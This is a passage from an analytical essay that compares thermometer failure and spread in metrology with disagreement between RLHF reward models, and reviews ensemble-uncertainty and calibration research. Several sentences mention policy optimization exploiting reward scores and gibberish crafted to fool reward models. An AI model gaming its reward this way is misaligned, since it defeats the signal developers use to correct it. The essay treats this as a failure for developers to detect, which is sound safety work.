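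Developers can estimate the raters' range by applying the overlap criterion to the raters. They can compare ordinary raters with specialists, or with a mechanical check such as running a program's tests, on cases that both can handle. If the two diverge as the cases get harder, the developers know roughly where to stop trusting the raters. Where neither specialists nor tests can judge the answers, developers have only Jalloh's inductive step and conformity, which can still rule out some scores. A program that crashes shouldn't outscore one that runs, and a proof shouldn't score well if its conclusion has a known counterexample. Such checks catch gross errors, but they can't rank two programs that both run or two proofs in which nobody can find a fault.

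## Telling ordinary spread from a failed instrument

Two reward models can score a response differently because no two instruments match perfectly, or because one of them doesn't work on that kind of response. The gap may look the same either way. A developer can report ordinary spread as an uncertainty and keep using the scores, but should give no weight to a score from a model that has failed. Thermometry has well-documented examples of both ordinary spread and failure.

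### Frozen mercury

The naturalist Johann Gmelin was in Siberia between 1733 and 1743 when his thermometer fell to −120 °F. NYU's notes quote his description of smoke that would not rise from the chimneys and birds that dropped out of the air as if dead. The mercury had frozen and shrunk as it solidified, so the column sank much further than the cold alone would have taken it. Gmelin was certain of the reading because he thought a thermometer could not be wrong in the way the senses could.

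Mercury shrinks by about 3.5 percent when it freezes. Liquid mercury in a glass thermometer would have to cool by roughly 400 °F to shrink as much. If only a fifth of the mercury freezes, the reading therefore drops by about 80 °F, from −40 to −120.

The reading alone did not show that the thermometer had failed. It even agreed with other signs of extreme cold, since birds were freezing. No explanation was available until the winter of 1759–60, when Joseph Adam Braun, in St Petersburg, saw mercury turn solid in a mixture of nitric acid and snow. This explained why very low readings were suspect, but it did not establish mercury's freezing point, because a mercury thermometer can't measure the temperature at which its own mercury freezes.

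Henry Cavendish designed an experiment to get around this problem, and Thomas Hutchins carried it out at Fort Albany, on Hudson Bay, in 1781–82. Hutchins placed a mercury thermometer inside a cylinder of mercury. The cold reached the outer mercury first. A pure liquid stays at one temperature while it freezes, so the thermometer held steady at −40 °F as long as the mercury around it was solidifying and its own was still liquid.

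One worry was supercooling, in which a liquid cools below its freezing point without solidifying. A reading taken then would be too low. Once crystals form, they release heat and bring the liquid back up to its freezing point, so the steady reading during freezing is more trustworthy than the lowest reading. A second worry was that mercury might not contract evenly so close to its freezing point. De Luc had argued in 1772 that it contracts evenly, but Hutchins's experiment could not test this, and better support came only in 1837, when Pouillet compared different instruments.

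A vote among thermometers would not have revealed Gmelin's error. An alcohol thermometer beside his mercury one would have read much higher, but the two liquids were already known to disagree. De Luc's mixing experiments later favoured mercury by a wide margin, so a vote weighted by reputation would have picked the thermometer that had frozen. The disagreement could have given Gmelin a reason to inspect the mercury, but he would have had to inspect it to learn which thermometer was wrong.

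### How far sound thermometers differ

Modern thermometers also disagree when nothing is wrong with them. The International Temperature Scale of 1990, which laboratories use worldwide, relies on platinum thermometers from about −259 to 962 °C. Each contains a coil of very pure platinum wire whose electrical resistance rises with temperature. BIPM's *Guide to the Realization of the ITS-90* explains how a laboratory turns resistance into temperature. It first calculates the ratio

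W = resistance at the unknown temperature / resistance at the triple point of water

The triple point, at 0.01 °C, is where ice, water and vapour coexist. A standard curve then gives the ratio W_ref for a reference thermometer at every temperature. Individual thermometers depart slightly from the curve, so the laboratory measures the departure at several fixed points and fits an equation to it. For temperatures up to the freezing point of aluminium, at 660 °C, the equation is

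W − W_ref = a(W − 1) + b(W − 1)² + c(W − 1)³

The freezing points of tin, zinc and aluminium determine a, b and c exactly. All thermometers calibrated this way agree at the fixed points, apart from measurement error, because the equation forces them to. Between those points they can differ, and metrologists call this non-uniqueness. It has three types, and the sizes below are in millikelvins (mK), or thousandths of a degree:

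| Type | What differs | Size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The permitted equation, for one thermometer | Standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.5 mK near 93 °C |
| 2 | The kind of thermometer | Possible only from about −259 to −249 °C, where the scale also allows a gas thermometer |
| 3 | The specimen, among thermometers of one kind | No more than about ±0.1 mK from −95 to 30 °C, and ±0.2 mK at 80 °C |

Type 1 arises because the scale's temperature ranges overlap. A laboratory that needs readings only up to 420 °C may leave out the cubic term and fit the equation to tin and zinc alone. The scale permits both equations, but they can assign two temperatures to the same resistance. The difference between them, as a resistance ratio, is

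c(W − 1)(W − W_tin)(W − W_zinc)

which is zero at the three shared fixed points and largest near 93 °C. Pearce, Rusby and colleagues (2024), in *Realizing the redefined Kelvin*, list six studies of this difference, in which the most extreme thermometers were off by −1.58 and +1.70 mK.

The figures for type 3 come from *Investigations of Type 3 non-uniqueness in standard platinum resistance thermometers* (Veltcheva, Garcia Izquierdo and colleagues, 2023). Laboratories in Britain, Spain and Poland each put six or eight thermometers from several manufacturers through the same comparisons. They measured each thermometer's resistance as a ratio to that of a reference thermometer in the same bath, so small changes in the bath's temperature cancelled out. The figures are upper limits because they still include some measurement error.

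BIPM's guide includes non-uniqueness in a thermometer's stated uncertainty by adding squares:

total² = (fixed-point uncertainty)² + (type 1)² + (type 3)²

At 93 °C, the guide's formulas give a non-uniqueness of about 0.48 mK for type 1 and 0.19 mK for type 3. If the fixed points contribute 0.30 mK, the total uncertainty, added in quadrature, is 0.60 mK, twice what it would be without non-uniqueness.

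Rusby and Pearce (2024), in *A further look at type 1 non-uniqueness in the international temperature scale*, consider an allowance of this size excessive. An error in measuring the tin or zinc point changes the two equations differently, so it looks like a disagreement between them. The uncertainty statement already includes such errors under the fixed points, and the allowance for type 1 non-uniqueness counts them again. Rusby and Pearce attribute about 60 percent of the spread between the two equations above to these errors. Pearce and colleagues report between 59 and 130 percent across all the overlapping pairs. A figure above 100 means that measurement error alone should have produced more spread than the laboratories observed.

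The dispute is about fractions of a millikelvin, and nobody involved suggests that the thermometers are broken. Metrologists can treat the spread as ordinary because they have measured it on well over a hundred thermometers and know that it must vanish at the fixed points. A thermometer also has to qualify as a standard. For example, its resistance at the melting point of gallium must be at least 1.11807 times its resistance at the triple point of water, which tests whether the platinum is pure and free of strain.

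Knowing the normal size of the differences made an abnormal result easy to recognize. When the Polish laboratory moved its thermometers from a liquid bath to a cryostat, a chamber for lower temperatures, the differences jumped to as much as ±12 mK. They were fairly repeatable, returning to within a few millikelvins when the cryostat warmed up again. Veltcheva and colleagues judged them too large for non-uniqueness and thought some parts of the cryostat were probably colder than others. If so, the thermometers were sound, and the comparison failed because they were not all at the same temperature.

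### Whether spread between reward models tracks error

Developers need similar evidence before they can treat the spread between reward models as an uncertainty. In particular, the spread should be larger where the scores are less accurate.

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested this on summaries of Reddit posts. A reward model may give two summaries nearly equal chances of being chosen because raters are split or because the model has seen too few similar examples. Researchers call the first aleatoric uncertainty and the second epistemic uncertainty. Only epistemic uncertainty shrinks as people supply more labels.

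An ensemble of reward models ought to distinguish ordinary disagreement among raters from a lack of evidence in the models. If every model gives the first of two summaries a 50 percent chance of being preferred, raters are probably split. If half the models give it 90 percent and the other half 10 percent, the average is still 50 percent, but the models lack the evidence to determine which summary raters would prefer.

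Gleave and Irving built each ensemble from one pretrained language model. They gave each member its own randomly initialized final layer, then trained its whole network on a separate random half of the comparisons. To test whether the spread was useful, they used the ensemble to choose which comparisons people should label. They repeatedly drew 16 comparisons at random and picked one, up to a total of 4,096. One rule picked the comparison on which the members' predictions varied most. Another used the scores of a randomly chosen member, and a third picked the comparison closest to 50–50. None of the three rules did significantly better than picking at random.

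This could have happened even if the spread were a good guide to error, for instance if all the comparisons were about equally informative. Gleave and Irving therefore ran a second test in which they knew the right answer. They trained one reward model on all the human data and treated its probabilities as the truth. They drew artificial labels from those probabilities, trained ensembles on some of the labels, and compared each ensemble's spread with its actual error on every pair of summaries.

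The rank correlation between the ensemble's spread and its error was 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36, with 42 members. By the paper's calculation, the spread explained no more than about 13 percent of the variation in error. Yet the ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated, in that summaries it gave a 70 percent chance of being chosen were chosen about 70 percent of the time. An ensemble's average predictions can therefore reflect how often it errs even when its spread gives little indication of which predictions are wrong.

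Gleave and Irving suspected that the members of their ensemble were too similar because they shared a pretrained model. Eisenstein and colleagues later found that reward models from different pretraining runs disagree more than those from the same run, which fits this explanation. In many recent ensembles, the members share even more. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) keeps the language model frozen and measures uncertainty as the standard deviation across several small heads. Banerjee and colleagues likewise describe an ensemble whose ten heads have only 20,480 trainable parameters in total. Such heads can differ in how they use the network's features, but none can learn a feature that the network lacks.

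The experiment covered one fairly narrow task and networks of at most 1.3 billion parameters. It also used existing pairs of summaries, which probably included few of the strange responses that optimization produces. Disagreement may be more informative about such responses, as it was when Bukharin and colleagues searched for responses that two reward models disagreed about.

### When disagreement equals error

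There is a theory of when disagreement measures error exactly. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues set it out in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021), a study of classifiers trained with different random seeds. Suppose that a share p of all the classifiers that training could produce choose answer A in a case with two possible answers, and the rest choose B. Two classifiers picked at random then disagree with probability

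p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

Now suppose that A is right in a share q of such cases. A randomly picked classifier is wrong with probability

p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q

If q = p, the two expressions are equal. The condition is a form of calibration: an answer that 90 percent of the classifiers choose must be right 90 percent of the time. Where it holds, a developer can estimate the error rate by counting disagreements, without any labels. The last column of the table shows what happens when the majority is right less often than its size suggests:

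| Share choosing A | Disagreement | Error if calibrated | Error if overconfident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 48% | 48% | 49% (A right 55% of the time) |
| 90% | 18% | 18% | 34% (A right 70% of the time) |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 20% (A right 80% of the time) |

Even on familiar cases, reward models can agree with each other while contradicting many of the preference labels. If 60 percent of raters prefer response A, every well-trained reward model should score A higher. The models then agree on the ranking but contradict 40 percent of the individual labels. Comparing the models with the majority view of several raters would avoid this problem, but it requires more labels for each pair.

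The equality also applies to averages over a whole set of cases, so a disagreement rate of 18 percent could correctly predict an error rate of 18 percent without showing which answers are wrong.

Kirsch and Gal raised a more damaging objection in a 2022 reply, where they found that calibration can get worse as disagreement rises. The equality between disagreement and error may therefore fail exactly where people want to use it. Checking whether the ensemble is still calibrated on new data requires labels for that data, and a developer who had those labels would not need to estimate the error from disagreement. This circularity resembles the problem of nomic measurement.

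In *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022), Baek, Jiang and colleagues relaxed the condition. They plotted how often each pair of classifiers agreed on familiar data against how often it agreed on new data. On many datasets the points lay close to a straight line. The classifiers' accuracies on familiar and new data then lay close to a line too, with nearly the same slope and intercept. A developer can fit the agreement line without labels for the new data and use it in place of the accuracy line.

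For example, suppose that pairs with 90 percent agreement on familiar data agree on 75 percent of new cases, and pairs with 80 percent agreement agree on 60 percent. Each point lost on familiar data then costs 1.5 points on new data. A classifier with 85 percent accuracy on familiar data should have about 67.5 percent on the new data. (The actual method transforms the percentages before fitting the line.)

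This regularity has been observed but not proven. Still, the two lines tended to appear or fail together, so a scatter of agreements with no clear line is a useful warning. The regularity applies to fixed sets of test cases, and these experiments don't show that a line fitted to one batch of responses would hold for the next batch that optimization produces.

### Tests on newer reward models

*RewardUQ* (2026) compares four ways to estimate a reward model's uncertainty. Two are ensembles, one with separate heads on a frozen network and one with small adjustments throughout the network. The third switches off random parts of the network and measures how much the score changes. The fourth calculates the uncertainty of a single linear head from its training data.

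Each method gives a response an interval of plausible scores. A prediction counts as confident if the intervals for the two responses don't overlap, and a good method should be confident often when it is right and rarely when it is wrong. No method was best throughout, and the choice of starting network mattered more than the choice of method. Methods that kept the network frozen did much better when it had already been trained as a reward model. Larger networks brought diminishing returns, which the researchers attribute to larger models being more overconfident.

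All four methods had well-calibrated intervals by the study's measure, with errors below 0.01 in the two network sizes it examined closely. But this measure penalizes an interval only when the observed frequency falls outside it, so an uninformative interval from 0 to 100 percent would have zero error. The study also left out optimization, so it doesn't show whether the intervals widen when a language model starts to exploit the scores.

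A different measure of uncertainty gave clearer results. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a single 8-billion-parameter model to compare two responses directly, which removes the prompt offset C(x). The model's uncertainty about a pair depends on how far the pair lies from the training examples in the network's internal representation. It was trained on fewer than 7,000 pairs. On two benchmarks that differed from those pairs, its average uncertainty was higher, and its accuracy fell as uncertainty rose.

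Xu and colleagues then sent the most uncertain pairs to DeepSeek-R1, a much larger language model that reasons before it answers. They tested this on RM-Bench, which often pairs a correct answer in a plain style with a wrong one in an attractive style. Sending the most uncertain pairs, about 27 percent of the total, raised accuracy from 68.0 to 76.6 percent, while sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs raised it only to 73.5 percent. DeepSeek-R1 also took longer on the uncertain pairs, which suggests they were harder.

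This is better evidence than a correlation on familiar summaries, because it covers unfamiliar cases and shows that the uncertainty helps locate mistakes. But random selection achieved nearly two thirds of the gain, so many of the model's mistakes must be among pairs with low uncertainty.

The evidence on choosing what to label is also mixed. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) reports that a new rule for picking uncertain pairs consistently improved on existing methods in reward model accuracy and best-of-n. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), whose title suggests a less favourable result, compares active and random selection with equal numbers of labels. Its active method selects prompts by the language model's uncertainty and then filters pairs by the gap in reward, so the paper doesn't test ensemble disagreement directly. It does suggest that the advantage of active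 selection may shrink when a strong language model already produces a rich set of relevant responses, because a random sample of them may be informative enough.

The spread between reward models therefore can't yet be used the way non-uniqueness is used for thermometers. It is related to error, but nobody can convert a standard deviation of 0.5 between reward models into a reliable margin around a score. The spread can still be useful as a warning, since that only requires distinguishing unusual cases from ordinary ones.

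### Setting the alarm

To set an alarm, a developer needs to know how much the reward models differ when they are working normally. This means putting their scores on a common scale, removing the offset for each prompt, and recording the spread on a set of familiar responses that none of the models trained on. A rule from *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026), which uses it to set the width of reward intervals, can then supply the limit. With n familiar cases and an acceptable false-alarm rate of α, the limit is the spread ranked

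⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉

from the smallest upwards, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 999 cases and a rate of 5 percent, it is the 950th smallest. A new familiar case then exceeds the limit at most 5 percent of the time, whatever the distribution of the spread.

The guarantee requires the new case to be exchangeable with the familiar ones, which roughly means that it comes from the same source and could have appeared anywhere among them. Off-distribution responses violate this assumption, which is acceptable for an alarm meant to detect them. However, the rule controls only false alarms and does not guarantee how many failures the alarm will catch.

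A 5 percent false-alarm rate may also be too high, because best-of-n with 64 responses would produce about three false alarms per prompt. Lowering the rate to 0.1 percent would make them rare, but it requires at least 999 familiar cases. With exactly 999, the limit is the largest spread among them, so a single odd case could determine it.

The limit should probably differ between kinds of prompt, much as the allowance for a platinum thermometer varies with temperature. Reward models might normally differ more about poems than about arithmetic, and a single limit would then produce constant alarms about poetry and miss failures in arithmetic. Any prompt offsets left in the scores would inflate the ordinary spread, making the limit too high to catch real failures. The double counting that Rusby and Pearce object to would also inflate the spread.

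Even a correctly set alarm only identifies cases to investigate. The Polish cryostat example is a reason to check the comparison first. A developer should make sure that every reward model received the complete prompt and response, in the format it was trained on, because a model that received only half of an answer may disagree with the others even though it is working correctly.

### Looking for an independent sign of failure

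A laboratory that suspects a platinum thermometer is faulty can measure its resistance at the triple point of water. A change in that resistance shows that the thermometer itself has changed. This check would not have exposed Gmelin's error, because his thermometer would probably have worked again once the mercury melted. Retesting doesn't help with a trained reward model either. Its parameters don't change when it scores an unusual response, so it will score familiar test cases exactly as before, and any evidence of failure has to come from the unusual response itself.

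Where a task has a checkable answer, that evidence can be as direct as Braun's solid mercury. A developer can compare the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution or run a program's tests. But such checks are informative only if some responses pass and others fail. Afrin and Shihab tried to use HumanEval, a set of programming problems with tests, to evaluate judges of a small language model's programs. The model's programs failed the tests for every problem, so the results could not show which judge was better at recognizing good programs.

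Another check is to change something that shouldn't affect quality, such as the style of a response, and score it again. A large change in the score is a sign of failure, and no second model is needed to see it. *Reward Auditor* found such weaknesses in most of the reward models it tested, so the check is sensitive. However, the check can show only that a score is unreliable, not what the score should be, and it can't detect an error that stays the same when the style changes.

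Xu and colleagues' distance measure is easy to calculate for any response, but it is indirect, because an excellent answer can be unlike anything in the training data and a wrong one can look familiar. Finding a large distance is like learning that the weather is colder than any the thermometer has been tested in, without knowing whether the mercury has frozen.

For most open-ended requests, the remaining options are a person or a stronger model. People easily recognized the gibberish that Bukharin and colleagues used to fool reward models, but they are less dependable when a response is fluent and subtly wrong. The results of Xu and colleagues on RM-Bench indicate where a stronger judge helps (accuracy in percent):

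| | Chat | Mathematics | Code | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 67.1 | 59.5 | 54.2 | 91.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76.8 | 95.7 | 87.8 | 92.0 |

DeepSeek-R1 is well behind the best models of late 2026, so a current judge would probably do better. Still, DeepSeek-R1's advantage as a judge was largest in mathematics and code, where a developer can often check the answer without a judge, and much smaller in chat, where outside evidence is harder to find.

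Afrin and Shihab found a related problem when they compared two anchors, their term for sources of evidence about quality from outside the ensemble. Both anchors were judge models from families other than those under test. The rank correlation between their scores was 0.42 on school mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where responses that scored higher on one anchor tended to score slightly lower on the other. A developer who checked a flagged response against either anchor might get a clear answer, but it would depend on which anchor they chose. Some of that disagreement may not be error, since two judges can each score consistently but reward different qualities in a response.

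## Deciding whether there is one quantity to be right about

If one judge model rewards brevity and another rewards thoroughness, studying a response more closely will not show which score is correct, because "good" could reasonably mean either.

Proxies can therefore disagree for three reasons. A proxy may be broken, like Gmelin's frozen thermometer. The proxies may lack information, like reward models trained on too few labels of some kind. Or the concept may have several reasonable successors in the new situation, and each proxy may correctly measure a different one. There is still a correct reading to find in the first two cases, but there may not be in the third, and a developer who keeps looking for one is likely to choose a successor without noticing.

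### Four attitudes to thermometers that disagree

When a mercury thermometer reads 50 and an alcohol one reads 44, people can interpret the gap in several ways. NYU's notes list four attitudes that Chang distinguishes:

| Attitude | View of the two readings | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Operationalism | Each type of thermometer defines its own quantity, so both are right | No type of thermometer can be more accurate than another |
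| Simple conventionalism | Whichever instrument people choose as the standard is right | A very inconvenient standard is as good as any other |
| Sophisticated conventionalism | People should choose the instrument that makes the laws of heat simplest | The choice may change when the laws do |
| Realism | Temperature exists independently of the instruments, and at most one is right | Nobody can compare a reading with the true value |

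The best-known form of operationalism, set out by the American physicist Percy Bridgman in 1927, holds that a concept means no more than the operations people use to measure it. Length measured with a ruler and length measured by timing a beam of light are then strictly two concepts. Operationalism guards against assuming that a familiar concept still applies in an unfamiliar range. But it also makes it meaningless to ask whether a new instrument measures the old quantity better, which is what thermometer makers wanted to know.

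Simple conventionalism would allow a water thermometer as the standard. Water shrinks as it warms from 0 to 4 °C and then expands, so it has almost the same volume at 0 and at 8 °C. By that standard, two lakes could have equal temperatures even though heat would flow from one to the other. A sophisticated conventionalist can reject the water thermometer because it makes the laws of heat flow awkward.

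Realists have often relied on theory to choose an instrument. In 1821 Pierre-Simon Laplace used the caloric theory, which treated heat as a fluid, to derive that the volume of a gas at constant pressure gives its true temperature. The result was nearly correct, but Laplace had identified temperature with the density of free caloric in space, and physicists later concluded that caloric does not exist.

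### The principle of single value

Regnault's test avoided theories of this kind but still needed the principle of single value. According to NYU's notes, Chang's principle is that no real physical property can have more than one value in a given set of circumstances. Two mercury thermometers that read differently in one bath contradict each other only if the bath has a single temperature. A strict operationalist could accept both readings as measurements of different quantities, temperature by mercury in crystal and temperature by mercury in ordinary glass.

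The test therefore can't establish the principle, because its results count for or against an instrument only if the principle holds. Chang thinks neither logic nor experience can justify the principle. People rely on it because they can't accept as real anything that violates it. Chang also allows that such principles may be false, and recommends improving them instead of refusing to state any.

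Disagreement can nevertheless count against a supposed quantity. Followers of the chemist William Irvine held that the heat in a body equals its heat capacity multiplied by its absolute temperature. Capacity rises when ice melts, so they could calculate how far the melting point lies above absolute zero:

distance from absolute zero = heat needed to melt the ice / increase in heat capacity

According to NYU's notes on a later chapter of Chang's book, Irvine put absolute zero at −900 °F, Lavoisier and Laplace obtained values from −600 to −14,000 °C, and Dalton's values ran from −4,000 to −11,000 °F. Crude apparatus may explain part of the spread, but better apparatus would not have made the results agree, because the formula assumes a relation between heat capacity and absolute temperature that doesn't hold. The inconsistent values helped to discredit Irvine's theory. The concept of absolute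 zero survived under a different definition, which puts it at about −460 °F.

### Thomson's absolute temperature

William Thomson wanted a definition of temperature that did not rely on any particular substance, and found one in the theory of heat engines. A heat engine takes heat from a hot body, turns part of it into work and passes the rest to a colder body. Sadi Carnot had argued in 1824 that the efficiency of a perfectly reversible engine depends only on the temperatures of the two bodies. Such an engine would be equally efficient whether it ran on steam or air, so its efficiency could be used to define temperature.

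Thomson's first definition, from 1848, made every degree worth the same amount of work per unit of heat. It relied on Carnot's assumption that an engine conserves heat, which James Joule's experiments led Thomson to give up. The second definition, from 1854, was

T₁ / T₂ = Q₁ / Q₂

where Q₁ is the heat the engine absorbs at temperature T₁ and Q₂ is the heat it gives up at T₂. If an engine absorbs 4 units and gives up 3, the hot body's absolute temperature is four thirds of the cold one's. With the cold body at the melting point of ice, about 273 degrees above absolute zero, the hot one is at 364, or about 91 °C.

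Neither definition mentions a substance, yet they produce different scales. The table is based on figures in NYU's notes, with ice at 0 and steam at 100 on every scale:

| Air thermometer | 1848 definition | 1854 definition |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 53.29 | 49.96 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 200 | 180.44 | 200.18 |

Thomson therefore still had to choose between his 1848 and 1854 scales, even though neither depended on a particular substance. Both scales put bodies in the same order from coldest to hottest, because the 1848 scale is roughly the logarithm of the 1854 one. Thomson preferred the 1854 definition because it stayed close to the air thermometer and gave a simple formula for the work an engine produces. A sophisticated conventionalist would approve of that reason, and a realist would add that both scales describe one property and differ only in how they divide it into degrees.

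Nobody can build a perfectly reversible engine, so Thomson needed another way to correct real thermometers. A thermometer filled with an ideal gas would follow the absolute scale exactly. Joule and Thomson forced real gases through a narrow opening, which would not change the temperature of an ideal gas. Most real gases cool slightly, and the size of the change shows how far the gas departs from the ideal. They calculated that an air thermometer reads 0.04 degrees too high at 40 °C and 0.41 degrees too low at 300 °C. Regnault's comparisons could not have revealed this error, because all air thermometers share it.

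The correction seems circular, because the formula for it contains the absolute temperature. In the version that NYU's notes attribute to Hugh Callendar and Henri Le Chatelier in 1887, a real gas follows

pv = (1 − φ)RT, with φ = 0.001173 × (p / p₀) × (T₀ / T)³

where p is the pressure, v the volume, R a constant, p₀ the standard pressure and T₀ the melting point of ice. Experimenters first put the air thermometer's reading into φ, use the result to recalibrate the thermometer, and then repeat the calculation with the better reading. The circle does little harm because φ is so small. At 300 °C and standard pressure, starting with a reading that is wrong by 0.4 degrees changes the corrected temperature by less than a thousandth of a degree.

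Chang says experimenters should check that the corrections to each gas keep shrinking, not just that one correction is small, and that different gases approach the same values. If both are true, the drift of a sulphur dioxide thermometer is an error that physicists can calculate rather than a rival definition of temperature.

### Agreement as evidence of one cause

In Chang's view, an abstract concept such as absolute temperature has no real values until people find a successful way to measure it, so the corrected readings do not approach values that already existed.

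A realist can reply that the agreement still needs an explanation. Gases expand when heated, platinum wires gain resistance, and ice melts, and these processes have little in common otherwise. A single property that affected all of them in simple ways would explain why instruments based on them agree, so the agreement is evidence that the property exists and deserves the name "temperature". The evidence is stronger if the instruments differ more in design and agree over a wider range.

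Agreement between differently designed measures makes it more likely that they measure a single property, but doesn't prove it. Suppose such measures agree 90 percent of the time when they measure one property and 10 percent of the time when they don't. If one in twenty everyday concepts corresponds to a single property, agreement raises the chance that a given concept does from 5 to 32 percent.

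Different properties can also rise and fall together across the whole observed range. Shoe size and vocabulary rank young children in roughly the same order because both increase with age. Someone who had studied only children might take them for two measures of one quantity, but adults with bigger feet don't generally have larger vocabularies.

The electrons in a solid and its vibrating atoms have the same temperature in equilibrium, when heat has stopped flowing between parts of the system, and every good thermometer then gives the same reading. *Slow Relaxations and Non-Equilibrium Dynamics in Classical and Quantum Systems* (2015) describes how, after a laser pulse, the electrons reach equilibrium with one another within femtoseconds, while the atoms' vibrations respond over picoseconds, roughly a thousand times more slowly. For a while the electrons have a well-defined temperature far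 above that of their surroundings.

A gap between two temperatures can also persist under steady conditions. *Sub-Kelvin optical thermometry of an electron reservoir* (2014) reports electrons in a semiconductor at 400 ± 50 millikelvin (thousandths of a degree above absolute zero), in a cryostat with a base temperature of 250 millikelvin. Both figures may be correct. If someone asked for the sample's temperature without saying whether they meant the electrons, there would be no single answer.

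A defender of the principle of single value can split the concept of temperature, since "electron temperature" and "lattice temperature" may each have one value even though "temperature" does not. This is harder when the readings differ because one thermometer is faster than the other. *Measuring effective temperatures in out-of-equilibrium driven systems* explains that a system can be in equilibrium on two time scales at once and have different properties on each. A fast thermometer and a slow one could then correctly give different readings, each predicting the direction of heat flow on its own time scale. In the model of *Validity of the zero-thermodynamic law in off-equilibrium coupled harmonic oscillators*, the parts of a system keep different effective temperatures even when in contact.

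Physicists are still looking for a single definition of temperature out of equilibrium. The review *Local Temperatures Out of Equilibrium* (2019) lists the features of an ideal definition, including that it is unique, measurable and widely applicable, and that it gives the ordinary temperature in equilibrium. A definition therefore has to achieve the uniqueness that Regnault could take for granted.

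These cases suggest that we can tell whether an instrument with an unusual reading is sound or broken by checking whether the reading predicts how the thing it measures behaves. The electrons' temperature predicts how the electrons behave, whereas Gmelin's reading of −120 °F predicted nothing about the air. Similarly, a reward model that disagrees with others may be sound if it reliably predicts the choices of some group of informed people. A model that gives high scores to gibberish probably doesn't predict anyone's choices.

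### The two successors of "it feels hot today"

In the AXRP interview, Armstrong traces two concepts back to the everyday remark "it feels hot today". One is temperature, which physicists now define by how a system's energy changes with its entropy. The other is the sensation of heat, which belongs to neuroscience and the study of experience. The two differ in ordinary life too. On a cold morning, a metal bench feels colder than a wooden one at the same temperature because metal draws heat from the body faster. A thermometer correctly reads the same on both benches, but a person who says the metal feels colder is also right, since they are describing the sensation.

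Armstrong thinks concepts in physics usually have one clear successor because the underlying laws turned out to be simple, and the everyday concepts were approximations to them. Human values are pieces of preference from many real and imagined situations, often in conflict, and did not arise as approximations to a simple law. Armstrong denies that they have a "true essence". Legal equality, for example, turns many inconsistent feelings about fairness into a workable rule. People who started again from the same feelings might arrive at a different rule.

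For Armstrong, extending values may still succeed even though they lack an essence, because there is then no single correct extension to miss and many results may be acceptable. Armstrong's example is the path from "all men are created equal" to votes for women, which went far beyond what the phrase's writers intended but is still recognizably a continuation of it.

Daniel Filan, the interviewer, objected that new extensions are too easy to invent. For example, a person's wish for a high bank balance could extend to wanting a low one once the Bitcoin blockchain, which is unrelated, reached a certain length. Armstrong replied that a sudden reversal like this can be ignored unless there is evidence for it in the person's past preferences or behaviour. This rules out arbitrary extensions but leaves those with real support, such as physical heat and felt heat.

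Whether people can replace human reports with an instrument also depends on which successor they want. The online essay *What Makes A Good Measurement Device?* imagines a neural network that learns to reproduce people's reports of how hot things feel. It argues that the network would be far less useful to science than a thermometer, whose readings predict which of two objects will cool when they touch. Its author adds in the discussion that "we do not get to choose the ontology", meaning that people have to discover which quantities are natural to measure.

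One reader answered that perceived temperature exists only in people's heads, so the only way to measure it is to ask them. If so, human reports might be the most valid measure available. Another replied that nobody knows exactly what such reports measure, so it is hard to predict how they will extend to new cases or which kinds of deception they will withstand.

A reward model closely resembles the network in the essay. The essay's advice seems right for responses whose consequences people can check without asking how good the response seems, such as a program that either runs or crashes. But the recipient's reaction is part of what makes a letter of condolence good, so no instrument could entirely replace that reaction.

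### What quantifying a concept can cost

Earthquake size also has two successors. *We Should not Align Quantitative Measures with Stakeholder Values* (Ohnesorge, 2025) describes how seismologists first used intensity scales with up to ten levels, whose criteria ranged from seismograph readings to "general panic". Maps made from residents' reports helped to show which places were dangerous. But nobody could show that two steps on the scale were equal, and the criteria sometimes assigned one earthquake different levels at the same place.

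In 1935 Charles Richter introduced a scale based on the amplitude A of the trace on a seismograph:

M = log₁₀( A / A₀(d) )

where A₀(d) is the amplitude of a standard shock at the same distance d. Keiiti Aki's later moment scale uses the product of the area of the fault that slipped, the distance it moved and the rigidity of the rock. It gives consistent values across regions and instruments. But an earthquake under a desert can have the same moment as one under a city, so the number is of little use for finding out which streets are at risk. In the twenty-first century seismologists revived intensity scales to study that risk.

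Ohnesorge concludes that quantifying a concept often requires changing its meaning in ways that no longer serve the people who cared about it. This conclusion rests mainly on the history of earthquake measurement, and one case is weak support for "often". The same history can also be read more favorably, since seismologists now use moment to study what happens at the fault and intensity to study what happens on the ground. The harm comes from using moment as though it still measured danger. A reward model could do similar harm if its developers redefined "helpful" as something easier to measure consistently and then used the score as though the meaning had not changed.

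Psychologists have argued for decades about whether mental attributes can be measured as successfully as temperature. Sherry, in *Thermoscopes, thermometers, and the foundations of measurement*, traces how temperature changed from a matter of more and less into a quantity, and applies that history to the dispute. *The Problem of Coordination and the Pursuit of Structural Constraints in Psychology* uses the same history to argue that psychology has progressed slowly partly because researchers overlooked how hard it is to link an observation to a hidden quantity. Optimists add that no attribute began as a quantity, so psychology's failure so far need not be permanent. Bringmann and Eronen took a similar view in 2016.

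By 2024 Eronen was emphasizing the differences from physics. *Causal complexity and psychological measurement* (Eronen, 2024) proposes, as a minimal condition, that a result can measure an attribute only if the attribute is one of its causes. "Impaired concentration" probably does not meet this condition. Patients use the phrase for a blank mind, intrusive thoughts and drifting off topic, which have different causes and effects. A questionnaire score may depend on any of these, in which case no single attribute called impaired concentration causes it.

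Statistics alone can't settle how many attributes there are. People who do well on one kind of intelligence test tend to do well on others, and many psychologists have inferred a single underlying factor. Eronen points to a rival model that explains the pattern at least as well, in which separate abilities strengthen one another as a child develops. This makes correlation between scores weaker evidence of a common cause. If clear answers tend to be accurate, one quality might produce both, or writers who organize their thoughts might catch more mistakes.

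### When people disagree and reward models don't

The usual method of training reward models assumes the principle of single value. *RewardUQ* explains that the method assumes a fixed reward function behind the labels and treats all variation in raters' choices as noise. If raters want different things, the method treats those differences as noise too.

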